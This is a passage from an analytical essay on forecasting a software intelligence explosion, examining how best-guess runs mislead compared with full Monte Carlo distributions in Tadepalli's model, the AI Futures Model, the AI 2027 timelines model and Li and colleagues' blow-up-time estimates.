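An explosion needs both ratios above 1, so whether one occurs depends on the minimum of the two. The ratios have medians of 1.07 and 2.01, but the median of their minimum is 0.99. A reader who looked only at the medians of the two ratios would wrongly conclude that an explosion is more likely than not.

The smaller of the two ratios is below 1.07 whenever either ratio is. The efficiency ratio, r_E, is below 1.07 in half of the draws, and r_C is below 1.07 in some of the others. The smaller ratio is therefore below 1.07 in more than half of the draws, so its median is lower than 1.07. It is only slightly lower because r_E is the smaller ratio in 80% of the draws.

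Both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns are above 1 in 56%, but in 7% of all draws the efficiency condition holds while the capability condition fails. Each further condition can only lower the share. Having enough computing for experiments could be one such condition. Tadepalli names it as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of the model. If there were an independent 80% chance that experiments would not hold research back, the share would fall to 39%.

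### A shared denominator

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently, but the two ratios are correlated because both have g_R in the denominator. If research labour has been growing more slowly than he thinks, AI companies got the same progress from less extra input, and both ratios are higher.

A positive correlation raises the chance that both conditions hold, because failures of the two tend to occur in the same draws. If the ratios were independent, both would exceed 1 in about 48% of draws (0.56 × 0.85). The shared denominator, g_R, raises this to 49%. The effect is small because g_R accounts for little of the variation in either ratio, so the correlation between their logarithms is only about 0.10.

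A stronger correlation between the conditions could have a larger, but limited, effect. One condition holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%, so the share in which both hold must be between 41% and 56%, whatever the correlation.

The true correlation may be higher than the simulated one. Tadepalli treats the inputs as independent because they come from unrelated data sources, but g_ν and s both depend on how fast algorithms improve. He calculates the software share as s = g/(g + ln 4.5), where g is a rate of algorithmic progress and 4.5 is the yearly growth factor of training compute. The range for s, 0.31 to 0.71, comes from applying this formula to an interval for g. If algorithms have improved faster than expected, both g_ν and s should be high. But even if the two were perfectly correlated, the share of draws with an explosion would rise only to about 52%.

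### Which unknown matters most

A best-guess run cannot show which unknown is most worth investigating, because it contains no uncertainty to divide up. Tadepalli uses his simulation for this purpose by calculating Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Let Y be 1 in a draw that gives an explosion and 0 in any other. The first-order index of an input x is

S = 1 − E(Var[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

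The variance of Y is p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws with an explosion, so here it is almost exactly 0.25. The fraction in the formula is the share of that variance that remains, on average, after we learn the true value of x but nothing about the other inputs, and the index is the share that learning x removes.

The index is 0.45 for efficiency growth, 0.11 for research labour growth, and no more than 0.02 for any of the other four inputs. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, essentially none give an explosion, so learning that efficiency growth is slow would essentially rule one out. Among the fastest fifth, 85% give an explosion. The efficiency condition holds in all of these draws, but the capability condition fails in the other 15%.

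The six indices add up to only 0.61. The other 39% of the variance comes from combinations of inputs, because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. For example, the tail index makes no difference if efficiency growth is very slow. Learning every input except efficiency growth would remove 24% of the variance, so the remaining 76% involves efficiency growth, either alone or in combination with other inputs.

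The capability condition fails in 15% of the draws, but an analyst who moved one input at a time away from the best guess, as Davidson did for the Full Takeoff Model, would conclude that it is safe. r_C starts at 3.45, and no single input can bring it below 1 within its range. The lowest value of k gives 1.37 and the lowest value of σ gives 1.35. With both at their lowest values, r_C is 0.53.

A Sobol index depends on the distribution that the modeller gave each input, and it can be low just because the range is narrow. Time-horizon growth has an index of 0.00, but this leaves out the choice of period used to estimate the trend. Tadepalli uses the trend since 2023. The trend for 2019 to 2025 has a doubling time of 196 days, or g_h = 1.29, which is outside his 95% interval. If the distribution were centred on that value, both conditions would hold in only about 40% of the draws. He chose the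 later period because it better matches the time in which AI companies have used AI for research, and that seems right. Within the data METR used, the trend looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human completion times through to the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

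The index for efficiency growth is large, so it would be useful for AI companies to publish data on that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training, because many new algorithms help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the resulting bias with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the efficiency gain appears to be about threefold. If the company tested the new algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP, the amount it used in 2025, the gain might be 2.5-fold. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion in which computing power stays fixed.

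Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before training compute has grown much. But even a small bias can matter in Tadepalli's model. A 10% cut in efficiency growth would lower the best-guess r_E to 0.96 and change the answer from yes to no. The share of draws with an explosion would fall from 49% to about 41%.

Some relevant data are beginning to appear. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published how the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how well they predict text before any further training, has fallen over time. OpenAI had already published similar data, but Kaplan noted that AI companies rarely do so. Pretraining loss alone does not give the growth rate Tadepalli needs, which is how fast the computing required to run AI on a fixed task is falling.

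### What the 49% means

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the distributions he chose. He adds that even someone who fully accepts the model cannot get a precise probability from it, because the data are noisy and describe past rather than current AI development. With 200,000 draws, the sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the uncertainty is all in the inputs and the equations.

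One way to test the number is to change how he combines the evidence on efficiency growth. He has four estimates. The fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test gives 1.17, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and gets half of the weight. The other three get a sixth each: 0.99 from the training of language models, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study that counts only those improvements in language models that work equally well at any scale. The weighted average is 0.92, which he uses as the median of a log-normal distribution. Other treatments are possible. Keeping his spread and the other five inputs unchanged, they give roughly these results:

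| Treatment of the four estimates | Median of g_ν | Best-guess r_E | Draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average as the median (published) | 0.92 | 1.07 | 49% |
| Weighted average as the mean | 0.85 | 0.99 | 42% |
| Weighted geometric average | 0.71 | 0.83 | 30% |
| Lowest estimate left out | 1.08 | 1.26 | 61% |
| Price estimate only | 1.17 | 1.36 | 66% |

The best-guess answer changes from yes to no within this table, and the share of draws more than doubles from the lowest row to the highest. Each of these treatments is defensible.

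The spread is also open to question, because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source but does not add the disagreement between sources. In the simulation, a value as low as 0.09 therefore has about a one in 300 million chance, although he gives the source of that number a sixth of the weight. One could instead pick one of the four sources at random in each draw, according to its weight, and then sample from that source's own interval. This makes very slow efficiency growth much more likely, but the share of draws with an explosion is still about 49%. That share depends on how much probability lies on each side of the threshold, which is near the middle of the distribution, so longer tails have little effect on it.

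Other measurements of algorithmic progress would move the result further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which would put r_E between 0.8 and 2.1. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, all of which would satisfy the efficiency condition. But these estimates describe the computing needed to reach a given capability, not the computing needed to run AI on a fixed task. The denominator is uncertain too. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would put r_E at 4.4 and lead to an explosion in almost every draw. Staff at the frontier companies are arguably the better match, since their models set the pace. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the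 other efficiency estimates go back to 2012.

The model's equations could make the estimate too high or too low. They leave out the computing needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. They also don't allow AI to take over all research tasks, which could make an explosion look less likely than it should. If AI did take over every task, there would be no human bottleneck, and only the efficiency condition would have to hold, which it does in 56% of the draws.

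The term "explosion" also covers very different outcomes, since a draw counts as an explosion whether the smaller ratio is 1.01 or 3. Roughly a fifth of the draws lie within 10% of the threshold. At a ratio of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5%. The 49% includes many cases like this, in which progress barely accelerates, and it does not show when the acceleration would begin.

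The choice between a single run and the full distribution matters for the policy lesson Tadepalli draws from the model. A government could rule out an explosion by holding the efficiency returns, r_E, at or below 1, however fast capability improves. At the best guess of 1.07, this means reducing them by about 6%. He notes that the size of the reduction depends on how fast efficiency is really growing. At the top of the 95% interval, where r_E is 2.52, the necessary reduction is 60%.

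## The AI Futures Model: linked parameters and a median run that leaves out the fast outcomes

Tadepalli's best-guess run produced an explosion, but only half of his draws did. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, a run with every parameter at its median has no runaway, but 38% of the simulations do. The AI Futures Project released the model in December 2025 to replace the ones behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's main forecasters, each run the model with their own parameter distributions. The simulation results below use Lifland's.

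### Three stages

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. To estimate when this will happen, the modellers use METR's time horizon, in this case the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% probability, and extrapolate it to the length they think an automated coder needs. They make the horizon depend on effective compute rather than the date, so its growth can slow when growth in chips and staff slows, and speed up as AI does more of the coding.

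Automated coders let a company set up experiments much faster, but running them still takes computing power. Further progress therefore depends more and more on research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete.

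In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it nears the limits of intelligence. The model dates three milestones along the way. One is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the margin between that researcher and the company's median one. The other two concern general ability, which the model estimates only very roughly from research ability. A top-expert-dominating AI at least matches the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. A superintelligence is better than the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional.

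### When better taste can sustain itself

Software efficiency, S, follows an equation of the same kind as before:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

T is research taste and X is experiment throughput, which combines coding labour with the computing power available for experiments. As before, β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. A new parameter, m, is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

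Holding X and the computing power for training fixed isolates the effect of taste. Effective compute then grows only through better software, so T is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, progress speeds up, which the modellers call a taste-only singularity.

They describe how strong it is by the ratio b, which compares each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed with the doubling before. With X fixed, that contribution is proportional to T, so one doubling requires S to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that stretch the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m), or 2^(1−β/m). The next doubling covers the same proportional distance at the new rate, so it takes b times as long, where

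b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The median parameters are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which give b = 1.21. Each doubling of taste therefore takes about 20% longer than the last, and progress gradually slows. Taste doubles once for about every four doublings of software efficiency, each of which takes about 5% longer than the one before. The returns to research, m/β, are 0.79, which is below the threshold of 1.

In 38% of the simulations, b is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7, which is roughly its value in the AI 2027 takeoff model at that model's median parameters. If b were 0.7 and nothing else intervened, all the doublings together would take 3.3 times as long as the first one.

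The median run falls on the more likely side of the threshold, unlike some of the invented examples earlier, but raising m by only 27% would put it on the other side. The value of m is mostly guesswork. The modellers estimated how quickly taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. Lifland considers the rate at which taste improves the most important parameter for whether a fast intelligence explosion happens, but he said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that hardly anyone has studied it, at least in public.

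### The spread of outcomes

The ratio b leaves out two things that the full model includes. Computing power keeps growing during the takeoff, and better coding still helps a little. Some simulations without a taste-only singularity therefore reach superintelligence within a few years anyway. Lifland also adjusts the results by hand to allow for what the equations leave out:

| | Simulations | Lifland's own forecast |
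|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median date | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| From automated coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| From automated coder to superintelligence in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Only 17% of the simulated takeoffs last between one and three years. A quarter are faster and most are slower, so the median simulation is a slow one and doesn't show how likely a fast takeoff is.

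Lifland made the dates later because the model probably has undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow AI progress. But he made the takeoff faster because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI companies with abundant automated labour could switch to research that needs less computing power. His correction to the three-year figure is as large as the whole share of simulations between one and three years, so his judgement affects this part of the forecast about as much as the simulation does.

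Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2030 and widened the range on both sides, leaving a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. He too shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

Lifland's forecasts show the same pattern as Davidson's simulation, in which subtracting median dates overstated the length of the typical takeoff. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates for the automated coder and for top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. He gave those figures before his 2026 revisions.

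The most likely year for AGI differs again. Lifland put it at around 2028 or 2029 for both himself and Kokotajlo, when their medians were 2035 and 2030 respectively. Lifland could therefore have given either around 2028 or 2035 as his best guess, depending on whether he used the most likely year or the median.

### Early and fast together

Simulations in which AI automates coding early tend to have fast takeoffs. The modellers checked this using the superhuman coder milestone, a stricter version of the automated coder that must also be much faster and cheaper than human engineers. Among simulations that reach it in 2027, 35% have a b below 0.7, about twice the share among all simulations.

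Part of the link comes from parameters that strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so a high value both brings that arrival forward and shortens the takeoff. The rest comes from the modellers' assumption that AI whose coding improves quickly also tends to improve quickly in research taste.

The link matters most to anyone preparing for a takeoff that is both early and fast. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of all simulations reach a superhuman coder in 2027. If a 2027 arrival and a fast takeoff were independent, multiplying by the overall 17% chance of a fast takeoff would give a 1.7% chance of both. With the link, the chance is 3.5%. The median run would be the same with or without the link, because correlations between parameters do not change their medians.

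Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because AI companies would by then have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power. The first methods to cross the threshold would probably also use that power inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

In the model, however, a later takeoff tends to be slower, for a reason unrelated to taste. Computing power grows more slowly in the 2030s, so a takeoff that starts then gets less help from new chips. On the model's website, with the settings available soon after its release, delaying the automated coder to about 2040 gave a takeoff of roughly four years, whichever time-horizon parameter caused the delay. The disagreement is partly about whether the growth of computing power matters more than the amount already in place. This uncertainty is structural, so drawing more samples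 cannot resolve it. If Kokotajlo's suspicion is right, a long wait for automated coding would not be a reason to expect a gradual takeoff afterwards.

### The singularity inside the AI 2027 timelines model

In the older timelines model, an assumption built into fewer than half of the runs dominated the median. The simpler version of the model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and extended the trend to the superhuman coder. In 45% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling time stayed constant in another 45% and got longer in the remaining 10%.

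If the first doubling takes t₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

and infinitely many take t₁/(1 − d). With t₁ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even before any speed-up from AI doing research.

A physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that today's time horizon does not appear in t₁/(1 − d). Going from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 28 months by the formula above. Starting instead from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, adds only 16 months. With a constant doubling time, it would add more than 13 years.

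Another critic, Peter Johnson, argued that the runs with a built-in singularity practically determined the median. The arithmetic supports him, because those runs are 45% of the total, and once they have finished, only one in eleven of the others must finish to reach half. In a test with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, while the median moved from 2027 to 2035. Those runs therefore didn't completely fix the median, but eight years is a small change for such an absurd starting point.

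*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, less capable AI must have a longer doubling time. On this view, AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 36 doublings behind, and its doubling time would be 4.5/0.9^36 months, or more than 16 years. The singularity would then be well over a century away. The two parameters are correlated, and the test combined values that the model's assumptions rule out, like the impossible draws that Davidson had to remove.

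That answers the objection about the starting horizon, but the median still depends heavily on d and on how many runs have a singularity. Lifland tried to estimate d from his own experience of coding projects, without checking what his answers implied for the forecast. One comparison of short and long tasks gave about 0.93 and another about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 64 months away at 0.93 and 15 months away at 0.7. The December 2025 model uses a median of 0.92. Kokotajlo found that a constant doubling time would push his forecast for the automated coder back five years, to 2034.

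The modellers also accepted several corrections. Fixing a programming error in how the model interpolated the speed-up from AI research moved the median by about nine months. Together, the corrections moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. 2027 was therefore still a serious possibility, although the change in the median alone would suggest that the 2027 forecast had collapsed.

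### What a median run is good for

When the AI Futures Project compared its old and new timelines models, it first gave the distributions and then switched to single runs with median parameters, "for ease of reasoning". The new model's run reaches a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's run with shrinking doubling times. The modellers could then divide up the delay:

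| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI research before coding is automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

A single run works well here because a reader can follow one path and see what each change does to it, which is much harder with thousands of overlapping paths. A single path is also easy to compare with history. When titotal extended the old model's median-parameter runs backwards in time, the runs fitted the past badly, which helped expose the programming error. The modellers then did the same with the central paths from the Monte Carlo simulation. These looked similar to the median-parameter runs, so the median run was fairly representative for this purpose.

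It was less representative in other ways. The old model has three types of growth to choose from, with no halfway point between a constant doubling time and a shrinking one. The modellers therefore needed two "median" runs, which reached the superhuman coder in January 2027 and September 2028. They used the first for the comparison because the new model's median run also has shrinking doubling times. The old simulation's median, August 2027, falls between the two.

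The problem is worse for takeoff speed. An explanation based on the median run describes a feedback loop that weakens, and leaves out how the other 38% of the simulations work. The project avoided misleading its readers by publishing that percentage alongside the median value of b, 1.2. A summary that gave only the median would omit the percentage.

The *AI 2027* scenario is close to a best-guess run written as a story. Lifland thinks it probably had too few surprises because a writer who picks the most likely course each month leaves out drastic events that are unlikely in any one month but likely over several years. An event with a 3% chance of happening each month would never appear in such a story, although the chance of it happening at least once in three years is 67%. Lifland also said that the title led some readers to focus on 2027 more than the team had expected.

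### A year of revisions

During 2026 the forecasts moved towards the fast outcomes. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, but this doesn't account for slower growth in computing power and staff.

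In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster time-horizon trend. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

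Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the method in the next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They conceded that it was unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They also noted strong disagreement about whether doublings get easier, which can change the forecast enormously. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and they extrapolate that speed-up beyond 1 until it reaches the level of an automated coder. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier, which is some reassurance that the assumption titotal and Johnson attacked had not determined the whole forecast.

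A much larger change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the forecasters, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

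Eleven months earlier, the median run had even the superhuman coder arriving only in December 2031. The full distribution gave a 9% chance that it would arrive before the old model's median date in 2027. The new forecast could still turn out wrong, but it predicts an outcome that the full distribution included and the median run left out.

Revisions towards earlier dates should also narrow the forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence for later dates can increase uncertainty, because it spreads the probability over more years in which computing power and staff grow more slowly.

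### A delay of two to three days

The project now also uses its model to judge policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Model to estimate that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the AI Futures Model slightly underestimates the effect.

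The same post has estimates for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones:

| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

All of these are medians too, and Lifland warns that the ones for the longer waiting period come from wide distributions.

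A forecast whose dates range over decades can still give a meaningful estimate, in days, of how much time the pause gains. If the modeller runs each set of sampled parameters twice, once with the pause and once without, the uncertainty about the date affects both runs and largely cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. A median of two to three days then means that the pause gains less than this in half the cases and more in the other half, so in a typical case the six weeks shrink by more than 90%.

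The median does not show how much more time the pause might gain. Suppose it gained 2.5 days in nine cases out of ten, and the full 42 days in the tenth because the company could not make progress without the new model. The median would still be 2.5 days, but the mean would be about 6.5. The median also does not show whether the gain is larger or smaller in the fastest takeoffs, where a few extra days would matter most. The modellers would have to report the delay separately for fast and slow simulations to show that.

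The figure also measures only time. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. The delay's value depends on how Anthropic uses the six weeks, and the model has no parameter for that.

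## How long a software explosion takes when returns to research are uncertain

In the feedback equation, a software intelligence explosion takes longer the closer r, the returns to research, is to 1. Most published estimates of r are too imprecise to show whether it is above or below 1. A forecast of the waiting time therefore has to allow for very long waits and for the possibility that no explosion happens.

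### Where the estimates of r come from

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of a field's output by the growth rate of its research input. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted more careful statistical models to several kinds of software. Chess gave them the best data, because the open-source chess program Stockfish is updated often and anyone can measure how much less computing each new version needs to play as well as earlier ones. Their estimate of r for chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a 13% chance that r is above 1.

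The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software are above 1, but the data for these are poorer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the evidence that returns are high enough for explosive growth as suggestive but not conclusive. *GATE* condenses these estimates into a single default of 1.25. A user who sees only that number would not know that the estimate for the best-measured field is below 1.

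Much of the difficulty in estimating r comes from its denominator, the growth of research input. For chess, the research input could be the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, so using it lowers the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues hoped the data would show which measure was right, but often no measure fitted the data significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect.

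Daniel Eth and Davidson judged in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill were less sure in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They first used the number of published papers as the research input, which gave central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI, according to Chan and colleagues. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its whole 90% interval is above 1.

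Ho and Whitfill then replaced the papers with a combination of computing and staff at OpenAI since late 2022. In log points per year, computing grew at 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. These figures give

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

A best-guess run would therefore predict an explosion only with the first measure of input. The second measure may give too low an estimate of returns, because OpenAI also benefits from outside research, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly.

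The equation itself may also be wrong, because automated researchers still need computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips is fixed in a software explosion. If extra labour can partly make up for scarce computing, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the quantity that must exceed 1 for an explosion is only a third of r. Their estimates then all fall below 1, with the highest at about 0.6. If labour cannot make up for scarce computing at all, there is no explosion whatever the value of r. A forecaster therefore has to assign probabilities to the alternative equations as well as to the values of r.

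### How much progress fits into a year

A software explosion can start without going far. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, better software could compress into one. It counts a tenfold gain in effective compute as a year of progress, and about half of that gain has come from software.

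Each run samples three quantities. The first is how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, with a median of eightfold. The second is r, the returns to research, at that point, with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, with a median of about 11 years of progress. As software improves, r falls towards zero, so every run eventually slows down and none reaches infinity.

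Based on the simulation, the estimated chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one is about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years is about 20%. Whether progress passes the three-year threshold depends mostly on the initial speed-up and on r, the returns to research. If r stayed at 1, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to reach that threshold, because it supplied only half of past progress. Slightly more than half of the sampled initial speed-ups are that large, and an r above 1 would increase the speed-up further.

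The chance of ten years of progress also depends on the ceiling. There is about a 60% chance that r starts above 1 and about a 60% chance that the ceiling leaves room for that much progress. Multiplying these gives 36%, and running the model with a constant r up to the ceiling gives 33%. The chance falls further, to 20%, because r declines well before software reaches its limits.

A best-guess run uses only the three medians. If r falls in a straight line from 1.2 to zero at the ceiling, this run gives a little over four years of software progress in the first year. It therefore puts progress above three years and below ten. Both results are more likely than not, but the run does not show the 40% chance of less than three years of progress or the 20% chance of more than ten.

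The ceiling is the weakest of the three inputs. Davidson estimated it by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the answers. He later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation assumed, which would make extremely large explosions more likely. But he also thought the model might be too aggressive, because r could fall below 1 after a few tenfold gains even if the ceiling were much further off.

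### The blow-up time when r is uncertain

Li and colleagues study how long the explosion takes. With r fixed at 1.386, the feedback equation blows up after 16.65 months. They then replace the fixed value with a log-normal distribution that has a median of 1.23 and 90% of its probability between 0.727 and 2.094, an interval they take from Chan and colleagues.

In the table below, Li and colleagues' published results are the 74% chance of an explosion, the 17.3-month median, the chances of waiting more than five or ten years, and the infinite mean in the last column. The other entries follow from the same distribution.

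| | All draws | Draws with r above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-up within 1 year | 25% | 33% |
| Within 2 years | 47% | 63% |
| Within 5 years | 63% | 85% |
| Within 10 years | 69% | 93% |
| Never | 26% | 0% |
| Median wait | 27.5 months | 17.3 months |
| Mean wait | infinite | infinite |

The median wait is 17.3 months among draws that lead to an explosion. It rises to 27.5 months across all draws, because the 26% in which r is at most 1 never explode and count as infinite waits. For half of all draws to explode, about two-thirds of the explosive ones must, and that takes ten months longer than it takes for half of them. The chance of an explosion within 17.3 months is about 37%, not the 50% a reader might infer from "median 17 months".

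A best-guess run at the median r of 1.23 gives exactly the overall median wait of 27.5 months, because the wait always gets shorter as r rises. The run at r = 1.386 underestimates that median by 11 months, because 1.386 is at about the 64th percentile of r. That run's result is close to the conditional median of 17.3 months only by coincidence.

The chance of an explosion here is 74%, much higher than the 49% in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which has a second condition. The chance also depends on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution with the same 90% interval is centred at 1.41, and using it raises the chance of an explosion to 84% and cuts the overall median wait from 27.5 months to 15.7. Li and colleagues say that their results check the calculation but do not support their choice of distribution.

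The wait is 1/(β(r − 1)g), but the calculation varies only r and uses best guesses for the other two parameters, with β fixed at 1.01 and the initial growth rate g at 0.154 per month. GATE's default for β is 0.32, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty. Using 0.32 makes every wait about three times as long, which raises the conditional median to 55 months and the overall median to 87. The chance of an explosion stays at 74%, so an estimate of r can show whether progress will accelerate without showing how soon.

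### Why the mean is infinite

The long waits come from values of r just above 1. Since T* = 1/(εg), the wait exceeds t months only if ε is positive but smaller than 1/(gt). For large t, this is a narrow strip next to zero. If the probability density of ε at zero is p₀, the strip contains a probability of about p₀ times its width, or p₀/(gt). Dividing by P, the chance that there is an explosion at all, gives

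chance of waiting more than t months, given an explosion ≈ p₀/(gPt)

In Li and colleagues' example, p₀ is 0.99, g is 0.154 and P is 0.743, so the chance is about 8.7/t, with t in months. The formula gives 14% at five years, close to the exact 15%, and 1.4% at fifty years.

This makes the mean wait infinite. If we group the waits into ranges that double in length (five to ten years, ten to twenty, twenty to forty and so on), each range is half as likely as the one before, but its waits are twice as long. Each range therefore adds the same amount to the mean, about six months, and the ranges continue without end.

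In a Monte Carlo simulation, the mean would typically rise by about 20 months with every tenfold increase in the number of draws. Two error-free simulations, one with 10,000 draws and one with a million, could therefore produce means more than three years apart.

A forecaster who finds r = 1.001 about as plausible as r = 1.01 can end up with an infinite mean, even without thinking that long waits are likely. To get a finite mean from this equation, they would need evidence against values of r just above 1, and no published estimate is precise enough to provide it. Estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, have a fat tail for a similar reason, since they also divide by an uncertain quantity that could be close to zero.

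### When discoveries arrive at random

Even someone who knew r exactly couldn't predict the exact date of an explosion, because discoveries come at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues model this by replacing smooth growth with separate discoveries, each of which multiplies software quality by the same factor. The wait for each discovery is random, but gets shorter on average as software improves.

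The table compares this randomness with uncertainty about r. The first three rows hold r at 1.386, and the last assumes smooth progress and an r above 1.

| | Mean wait (months) | 5th to 95th percentile (months) | More than 5 years | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each discovery adds 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically never | practically never |
| Each discovery doubles quality | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 0.01% | practically never |
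| Each discovery multiplies it by ten | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 4% | 0.07% |
| Uncertain r | infinite | 5.4 to 176 | 15% | 7.4% |

If progress consists of many small discoveries, the lucky and unlucky waits nearly cancel. With a few large discoveries, the total time varies more, but very long waits are still rare. Later discoveries come faster and faster, so a very late explosion requires an exceptionally slow start. The chance that the first discovery has still not come falls by a constant factor each month, which gives the total time an exponential tail and therefore a finite mean. Uncertainty about r has a different effect because a value just above 1 slows the whole sequence.

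Research can reduce the uncertainty about r, but Li and colleagues show that the randomness of discoveries stays just as large relative to the time remaining, however close the explosion is. They therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. If each discovery doubles quality, a response that takes twelve months has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to be ready in time in 95% of cases. The calculation begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even an immediate start would be too late in 14% of cases.

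### What cuts off the tail

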